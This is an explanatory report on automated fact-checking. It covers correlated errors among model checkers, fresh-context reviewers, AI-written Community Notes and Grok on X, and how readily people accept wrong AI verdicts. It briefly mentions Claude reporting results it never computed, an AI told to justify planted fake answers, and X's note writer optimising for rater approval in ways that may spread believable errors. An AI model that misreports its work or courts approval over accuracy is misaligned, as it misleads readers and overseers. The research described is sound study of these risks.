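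Suppose each checker wrongly passes 10% of false claims. Out of 200 false claims, one checker alone would miss 20. Adding a second would reduce that to 2 if their errors were unrelated, because both would pass only 1% of the claims (0.1²). If the correlation between their errors (r) were 0.5, both would pass 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 11 claims.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors on false claims. At that correlation, 3.3% of the false claims in the example would get past both checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which would raise that share to 4.5%.

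Kohli's nine models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from or contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A group of n checkers is worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, the nine models were worth only 2.2 votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

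Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, the best current models may share more of their remaining errors than the older models in these studies did.

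*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, an even higher figure. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Asking one model the same question many times has a similar weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and would make fewer errors on easier questions. But repetition mainly removes random errors, and a model that has learned something false will keep repeating it.

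### Different or more accurate?

Using a checker from another model family may reduce shared errors less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

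By the formula, if two checkers each miss 10% of false claims and r is 0.5, lowering r to 0.4 reduces their shared misses from 5.5% to 4.6%. Halving each checker's miss rate instead reduces them to 2.6%. A publisher choosing a second checker should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its model family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates by small models, found that pairs from the same family didn't have noticeably more similar errors than other pairs.

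Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, both have made a mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the test set. The method can't expose an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

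The models in these tests judged from what they had learned in training or from the text they were given. A verification agent can also search, so a second copy may find a document the first missed. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists this as one reason a model can usefully check its own work, and another is that it can concentrate on one claim at a time. But two copies that send similar queries may open the same misleading page, so it makes sense to give the second a different task, such as looking only for evidence against the claim. A specialist who audits the verdict can also bring different knowledge.

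### What isolation throws away

Separate checks of related claims often retrieve the same pages. Cao, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MERMAID* that this wastes searches and makes the verdicts less reliable, because each agent may add its own irrelevant material.

The MERMAID system keeps a store of evidence. It first breaks a claim into its subject, its object and the relation between them, then looks in the store for passages about the same people or things. An agent reads these passages, searches for any missing evidence, and gives a verdict. The system then files the new evidence under the relevant names, with the search query and the time.

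The researchers ran the system with GPT-5-mini on five test sets, with and without the store. The store reduced searches and other tool calls from 1,840 to 948. Macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose by 0.02 to 0.06 on all five sets. The largest gain was on scientific claims, where tool calls fell least, so the recalled evidence seems to have improved the model's judgment as well as reducing searches.

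This is good evidence against isolated searching, but not against fresh contexts. MERMAID starts each claim with an empty history and adds only the stored evidence that seems relevant, so the agent doesn't see its earlier reasoning about other claims. A publisher can do the same by sharing documents between checks while keeping the checks separate. A misleading page in the store can then affect many verdicts, so the store should keep links to the original pages.

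Isolation can also hide contradictions between claims, such as the two population figures for one city in the earlier example. Shared evidence might reveal the problem, but only if the agent recalls the right passage. A separate review of the whole article is more dependable, though Song's results suggest that it will also miss many contradictions. Fresh sessions given the whole text found only 37% of the planted inconsistencies.

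### Anthropic's advice and its science reviewer

Anthropic recommends having work reviewed in a fresh context in its guide to Claude Code, its programming agent. When Claude finishes a piece of work, it can start a subagent, a separate copy of Claude with its own context. The subagent sees the changes and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning behind the changes, and reports any problems to the session that did the work. The guide's advice is based on what has worked for Anthropic's own teams and other programmers, which is useful but weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

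The guide also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. It advises telling the reviewer to flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. For fact-checking, that would mean asking only for false or unsupported claims, not comments on style.

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises keeping small tasks, and steps that depend on each other, in one session. Subagents report to the main session but can't communicate with one another, so they are a poor choice for work that needs coordination. For the same reason, it is probably better to check a total and the figures that make it up in one context.

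Anthropic says the built-in reviewer in Claude Science, its tool for researchers, rereads Claude's recent answers together with the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what Claude ran. The reviewer can therefore notice that Claude reported a result without running the calculation, or that a number in the answer differs from the one in the file. A reviewer with only the finished text could not tell that the calculation was never run, because an invented result can look just like a real one.

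The reviewer also checks whether citations support the claims attached to them and whether a reference leads to the right article. Much of its work is checking sources, including Claude's own records. It doesn't rerun the analysis, so it can pass a number that matches the file but came from a faulty calculation. When it finds a problem, Claude either corrects the work or explains why the objection doesn't apply. In Tanveer's experiment, the original model ignored most of the mistaken objections, but it also left 9 wrong answers unchanged after the same-model reviewer had rejected them. The objections that Claude dismisses are therefore worth reading.

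The reviewer can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow from the method Claude used, but it doesn't check whether that method was right for the research question. For example, Claude might compare average incomes in two cities to answer a question about typical households, even though a few very rich residents can distort the average. Even if every number matched the record and every citation were sound, the researcher would still have to notice that the median was the better measure.

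## Automated fact-checks in public use on X

On the social network X, formerly Twitter, AI systems check posts in public, unlike Claude's reviewer, which works in private. Some write Community Notes, short sourced corrections that X shows under a post only if human raters approve them. Others are chatbots, mainly X's own Grok, which reply to anyone who asks whether a post is true, without a person approving the reply first.

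### How raters approve a note

Contributors to Community Notes propose notes and rate each other's. A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. X doesn't simply average the ratings, because a large group with one political view could then push through notes that suited it. Its software tries to separate what raters think of the note from what their politics would lead them to say. In simplified form, it assumes that

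rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all of these from the ratings alone, giving similar viewpoints to people who have tended to agree. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint closely follows politics, with negative numbers for people who rate like the left and positive numbers for those who rate like the right.

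Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes, and 80 of the 100 find each note helpful. The first note's supporters are all the left-leaning raters, while the second's are four fifths of each group. If the viewpoints are −0.5 and 0.5 and the baseline is 0.4, the first note gets a helpfulness of 0.1, because its slant explains the rest, and the second gets 0.4. X shows notes whose helpfulness passes a set threshold, so the second note has a much better chance of being shown, even though both have the same average rating.

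The same software rejects notes that raters clearly find unhelpful and keeps every other note in a queue marked "Needs More Ratings". Most notes never leave that queue. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that X never shows any note on 91% of the posts for which someone has proposed one.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X, describe the rules for these writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must first submit 50 notes that don't go to raters. At least 95% of these need working links, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its results. It may submit 50 notes a day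 if the notes X shows outnumber the rejected ones by 10% of its recent output, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. None of these rules tests whether a note is true, which X leaves to the raters.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets of notes 108,169 ratings.

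Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes on average. This table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "Helpful":

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The advantage was smaller among people with stronger views, especially on the right. Li and Bakker count anyone with a viewpoint above 0.15 as right-leaning. On their fitted curve, the AI advantage would disappear at about 0.55, and people further to the right would prefer the human notes. This is only what the curve implies, but it suggests that some right-leaning raters like AI notes less than the group's average shows.

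The advantage of AI notes also varied by topic. On the scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.17 on health and medicine and about 0.15 on conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It was 0.07 on international conflicts. On AI-generated images and videos it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Li and Bakker's system had no special tool for detecting them.

It also had less information about these posts than people did. When it found too little evidence to write a note, people went on to write one in 73% of cases for AI-generated content and 94% for sports posts. A publisher could use a similar record to decide which subjects to send straight to a person.

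The AI notes' advantage is smaller than these averages suggest when the same rater judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these 21,978 comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. Raters could also see which notes came from an AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings in either direction.

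### Why X showed fewer of the AI notes

Although the AI notes had better ratings, X showed only 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing explains much of the difference. During the study, AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes therefore collected more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for AI notes.

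A note with few ratings gets a lower score than an equally well-liked note with many, because the software pulls every score towards zero and the pull weakens as ratings accumulate. Suppose this pull has the same effect as 20 extra ratings with a score of zero. A note that would otherwise score 0.40 would then get 0.21 after 22 ratings (0.40 × 22 ÷ 42) and 0.29 after 51 (0.40 × 51 ÷ 71).

Li and Bakker tried several ways to give the two kinds of note equal exposure:

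| Notes compared | AI notes that X showed | Human notes that X showed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

With equal exposure, the gap nearly vanishes, but the AI notes have no clear lead. In their main test of this, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then reran X's scoring software. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes averaged a score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But with so few ratings per note, only 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have appeared, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

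Another comparison, however, slightly favored the human notes. When Li and Bakker paired the AI and human notes on each post and gave every post equal weight, the AI note had the higher score on X in 46.4% of the pairs. The AI writer was probably about as good as the people who wrote notes on the same posts. Its one consistent advantage was that raters rejected fewer of its notes (1.1% against 4.1%), a gap that remained among notes with at least 30 ratings.

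### Seven months of notes across X

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* is a much larger study, covering 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts and about 392,000 by people from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, which seems to clearly favor AI. The counts come from public data, so anyone can check them, but R Street's interpretation deserves some care. The institute is an American free-market think tank, and it uses these results to argue against European-style regulation of online content and for a federal law to override some state AI laws.

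R Street compared all AI notes with all human notes, regardless of which posts they were on. People can write notes on any post, including ones that hardly anyone will see. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, and a writer that chooses badly is allowed fewer notes a day. X showed 18.0% of the human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study, twice the human average in R Street's data. The choice of posts may therefore explain much of the difference R Street found between AI and human notes.

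Another problem is that R Street counted human notes saying that a post is *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, as Wack and Warren (2026) confirmed in *Fact-check?* by reading the scoring code, and AI writers can't submit them. These notes made up 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's data, and leaving them out would raise the share of human notes shown from 8.9% to about 10.9%.

R Street's other main figure covers only notes that X had either shown or rejected. Among these, X had shown 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. The same problem exaggerates this gap, because a note saying that a post isn't misleading can count as rejected but never as shown.

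This calculation leaves out most notes, because only 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human notes had a verdict when R Street downloaded the data. R Street attributes this mainly to a shortage of raters, but its own numbers suggest another reason. It divided the roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes into those with too few ratings and those that X's software had blocked because their support came too heavily from one political side. The first group had 7,040 notes, which leaves some 15,500 in the second, or about half of all the AI notes.

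If those blocked notes counted as failures, the success rate for AI notes would be about 26%, not 88.8%. R Street gives no matching figure for human notes, so readers can't redo the comparison from its report. A blocked note may be accurate, but the system is meant to get people with different views to agree, and half of the AI notes failed to do that.

R Street also estimates that X would show 6,193 more AI notes if raters evaluated all 7,040 unrated ones. It optimistically assumes that these notes would do as well as those that already have a verdict. Raters may have skipped many of them because the posts were obscure or the notes added little.

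R Street's argument is more convincing on the raters' time. X collected 304 ratings for every AI note it showed and 908 for every human note. Part of that difference also comes from the choice of posts, but choosing posts well is a useful skill when volunteers can't read everything.

### Helpful is not the same as true

Neither study checked whether the notes were true. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and they can base that on its tone, its links or whether they already believed it. They may keep a true note from ever appearing because it annoys one side, or let a false one through because it sounds neutral and nobody opens the sources.

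Raters can give reasons for their verdicts. In Li and Bakker's study, they said the note had good sources in 58.2% of favorable ratings of AI notes, against 51.2% for human notes. They were also less likely to criticize AI notes as argumentative or biased. But they called the note incorrect in a similar share of critical ratings, 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes. AI notes drew less criticism overall, so the similar shares don't prove that they contained as many errors as human notes. The reasons do suggest that raters preferred AI notes more for their sources and tone than for their accuracy.

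The preference for the AI notes' sources seems justified. The AI notes cited Reuters nearly five times as often as the human notes did, while the human notes were much more likely to cite other posts on X. The websites cited in the AI notes also had slightly higher independent ratings. But a page from a good website may not support the claim it is cited for, as Onweller and colleagues found with research reports.

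The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. In R Street's data, raters cited this reason in 50.6% of unfavorable ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. One AI note correctly pointed out that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Other AI notes corrected jokes. A publisher that uses an AI checker can expect similar objections to opinion pieces and humor, which may be accurate but pointless.

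Some evidence suggests that notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, and sources on vaccines are unusually good. Nobody has measured the accuracy of a broad sample of AI notes.

### Two kinds of failure

In October 2025, the television network MSNBC posted a video of a large crowd in Boston at a No Kings protest, one of a series of demonstrations against President Trump. An AI writer with the username Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that the video was from 2017. The BBC and the news-rating company NewsGuard both confirmed that the note was wrong. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that raters never approved the note, so most users couldn't see it on the post, but contributors could, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz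 repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation.

The false claim spread even though the raters made no mistake, because many people can see a proposed note before anyone has judged it, and a screenshot of a draft can look official. The same could happen if a magazine's internal fact-checking report leaked with an unreviewed accusation of error in it. The AI writer eventually posted a correction with a picture of its mistaken note.

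CJR also found notes that wrongly implied Trump was not president. One said that an incident involving the US immigration agency had taken place in September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another called Trump a private citizen. Raters stopped both notes.

The models behind these notes had probably learned about American politics from text written before Trump's second term. Giving the models today's date and making them search for current office-holders would be more useful than a fresh context, which would not help because the outdated belief comes from training. People notice this error at once, so it is less dangerous than a wrong date on a video of a crowd.

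### Who writes the notes now

Within a year, AI writers were producing a large share of Community Notes. CJR estimated in November 2025 that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put the share of AI notes at 11% in December and about 18% in the first weeks of January. It found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

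In June, a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. X's own Community Notes team runs it through several accounts. Miller and colleagues, who built it, say it uses the same public interface as outside developers and is subject to the same limits. On posts where both it and someone else wrote a note, its note came first 60% of the time, so the delay that held back Li and Bakker's writer now affects the largest writer less.

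The system drafts notes with two versions of Grok, one of which had extra training on Community Notes data. Other models then try to predict whether raters will like the draft. After submission, another model watches the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. This saves raters' time, and the system used only 22% of all ratings to produce its 52% of visible notes. But X is also training and selecting its notes to win approval. If raters tend to believe a certain kind of mistake, the system may learn to make it more often. An independent audit of a few hundred visible notes each month would reveal this problem, which would not show up in the ratings.

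R Street warned that a few unknown operators could come to control most of the corrections people see. The operator of the AI that writes the most notes is now known, but it's the company that owns both X and Grok. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and the code is public, which gives outsiders some protection against deliberate slant but less against unintentional errors that Grok repeats.

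AI notes seem mostly to have added to the human ones. X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, everyone else's notes came to about 89% of the earlier total (1.86 × 0.48), so visible human notes had fallen by at least a tenth. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones, so people evidently still find things that the AI writers miss.

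### Asking Grok instead

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to the two bots in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of everything people asked them. A September 2026 revision of the study lowers the count to 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren.

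The main attraction of automated fact-checks is speed. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Grok usually answered within about a minute. X eventually showed a Community Note on only 968 of the posts (3.3%), and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. By then, most of the people who will ever see a post may already have seen it. *Needs More Ratings* reports that about 80% of likes, shares and other engagement usually comes before a note.

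Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Nobody checked all of these verdicts, but the researchers gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model. Among the posts it could settle, that model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, though the two models may share some mistakes.

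Grok's quick answers are harder to check than AI-written Community Notes. Only 30% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's study named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Readers who doubt an answer therefore often have to search for evidence themselves. Every AI-written note in R Street's data had at least one link that readers could open.

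However, fewer people see a wrong answer from Grok than a wrong note. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached many people beyond the one who asked, whereas a visible note appears to everyone who sees the post.

### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's verdicts agreed with the professionals' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The bots therefore did worse than another fact-checker would have, but because the professionals often disagreed, these figures don't mean that the bots were wrong about nearly half of the posts.

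Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API, which lets developers send requests directly to a model, did better. The rate at which they agreed with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Wack and Warren report that the revised study uses 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

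It isn't clear why the public bot did worse. It may have had different instructions or done less searching, and it has to write a short reply in the middle of an argument between users. A good test result for a model doesn't guarantee that a product with the same name will do as well, so a publisher should test the exact set-up its staff will use, including the instructions and search tools.

The two bots also disagreed with each other. On posts that both had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They differed less sharply on the rest. So when both gave a clear verdict, they contradicted each other at least a fifth of the time (13.6 ÷ 66.2). At least one bot must have been wrong in those cases, but a person who asked only one would not have seen the contradiction.

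Automated fact-checks are especially error-prone when news moves fast. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. These results come from models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

### What the answers do to readers

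In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. An answer may therefore persuade someone partly because they trust the brand. Community Notes partly avoid this problem by requiring approval from people who usually disagree with each other, but a verdict takes several hours, and most notes never get one.

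Grok may also be making that wait harder to shorten. Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to predict how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than predicted. Something else may have caused part of the decline, since the prediction rests on a short period. But if Grok did draw volunteers away, more AI writers could replace only those who write notes, because X's rules still require people to rate the notes.

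## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Human review makes automated fact-checking safer only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. Unlike a rater on X, who decides whether a note is helpful, a publisher's reviewer has to decide whether a verdict is right, usually with the machine's fluent reasons for it already in view.

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. The simplest measure is how often people do this, but they might have misjudged the same claims without the machine. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, therefore say people over-rely only if they judge the claims the machine got wrong less accurately with its help than without it. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct verdict from the machine.

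### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

An early experiment on this used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge claims based on Wikipedia, half of them false, whose writers had tried to make them hard to check. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. This table shows how often they were right, depending on whether ChatGPT's own verdict was right:

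| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's case for and against | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation agreed with it 65% of the time. People with no help got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the explanation raised the error rate by about 14 points. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people.

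The problem was not visible in overall accuracy, which was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages. The explanations also saved workers a minute and a half per claim. But ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so a worker who always copied its verdict would have beaten the average in both groups.

If the rates in the table held for other models, people would judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right about more than roughly 70% of claims. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would catch only 35% of the model's mistakes with explanations, against 54% with passages. A publisher that pays reviewers to catch mistakes should care more about the share of mistakes caught than about overall accuracy.

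Workers who recognized that an explanation was wrong often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then said that he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. Current models probably contradict themselves less often, so reviewers have fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

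Showing people the case for and against each claim removed the over-reliance, but they then did worse when ChatGPT had been right. ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for almost anything. Given the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, it wrote one text confirming the claim and another explaining that he was fifth. Some workers believed the text that confirmed the claim.

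### Sending people only the doubtful claims

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to use people only where they were likely to do better than the machine. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users, and had careful human raters establish which were accurate. They trained a model to split each sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, and give reasons and a verdict. The model did this 50 times for each sentence. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that reached it as the model's confidence.

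The researchers also recruited 475 people online, not chosen for fact-checking skill, who rated the same sentences without the model's help. For the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers replaced its verdict with the majority verdict of these people.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
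| The model | 87.7% |
| The model, with people rating the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the model had found | 91.3% |

On the doubtful sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time, so routing those sentences to people helped even though people were much less accurate than the model overall. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure it.

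The model made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences. No person reviewed the sentences containing the other 125 or so, because the model's confidence was high. Even if reviewers had corrected every mistake in the doubtful sentences, accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

### The evidence without the verdict

The last row of the table depends on what reviewers see. Jain and colleagues tested this separately by dividing raters into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time.

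Only the display that combined the search results with the selected quotations clearly improved on this, raising accuracy to 73.3%. Accuracy rose when the model's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%).

Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the model was right, at 84% to 86%. But when the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also led people to over-rely on the model. Several warnings on the displays that the information might be misleading didn't prevent this over-reliance.

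One group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Seeing both neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the text was so long that people ignored it.

The model was unusually weak on these sentences, so its verdicts were worse advice than usual. When a publisher sends a claim to a person because the model's confidence is low, it makes sense to hide the verdict. On easier claims the verdict would be right more often, and reviewers would lose more by not seeing it.

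Raters from the same pool improved with practice, from 75.1% on all the sentences without help at the start to 82.7% in a later round. By then, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the doubtful sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. Practice may also explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the experiment that produced the higher figure was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. A magazine's fact-checkers check claims every day, so they may gain even less from such help.

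### Experiments with newer models

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a 2025 model. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had drawn from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible fakes. People could consult the whole article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI-written explanation.

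| What people could consult | Answers accepted | Judgments correct | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | 33 |
| An AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | 25 |

The share of wrong answers caught is calculated from the previous two columns, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance, but people who saw the explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others and were just as sure of their judgments.

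The test was harsh, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, including the fakes. An AI that actually checked the answers would have rejected more of the fakes. The model was also small, and people who read its explanations couldn't open the article.

Access to the evidence seems to help people catch mistakes. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. For each verdict, they chose whether to use it or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and adding a written explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

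Almost everyone in this experiment looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow a link to another site, only 10% to 28% did so. But explanations made people less likely to open everything, and a "do more research" button let them avoid deciding, which an editor on deadline may not be able to do. Jain and colleagues' raters also saw the quotations and still followed wrong verdicts. Showing evidence on the screen probably reduces over-reliance without eliminating it.

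Expertise may also help people catch mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' first audit, the agent's wrong verdicts rarely misled the specialists. The specialists had judged each claim before seeing the agent's verdict, which other research suggests can reduce over-reliance.

The benefit of routing doubtful questions to people has been harder to repeat. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and people on questions ranging from factual searches to graduate-level science. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. Jain and colleagues'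 raters had been much closer to their model's accuracy, so routing had more room to improve the results.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in October 2026 with 416 people and 3,957 items. About three in eight items were factual questions, and the rest included judging whether an AI had behaved deceptively or unsafely. Three-person panels were right on 62.5% and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. But across 260 set-ups, routing each item to one or the other did slightly worse on average than always using the better of the two.

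Some panels saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. On the items that Sonnet had got wrong, these panels were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for panels without suggestions. On a set of factual questions, overall accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the suggestions. The model that wrote them couldn't search the web, whereas the Sonnet that answered these questions alone could, so the drop partly reflects the assistant's lack of web search. The researchers also warn that the comparison between groups wasn't strictly randomised.

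The study gives one good reason to keep people involved. The panels' errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated with each other at 0.60. A person is therefore a more independent second checker than another company's model, as long as the person hasn't seen the first model's answer.

### When the reader is the last reviewer

Readers usually get a chatbot's answer directly and have to notice any mistakes on their own. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by GPT-3.5, and others saw fact-checks written by people.

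The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's did not, although ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines.

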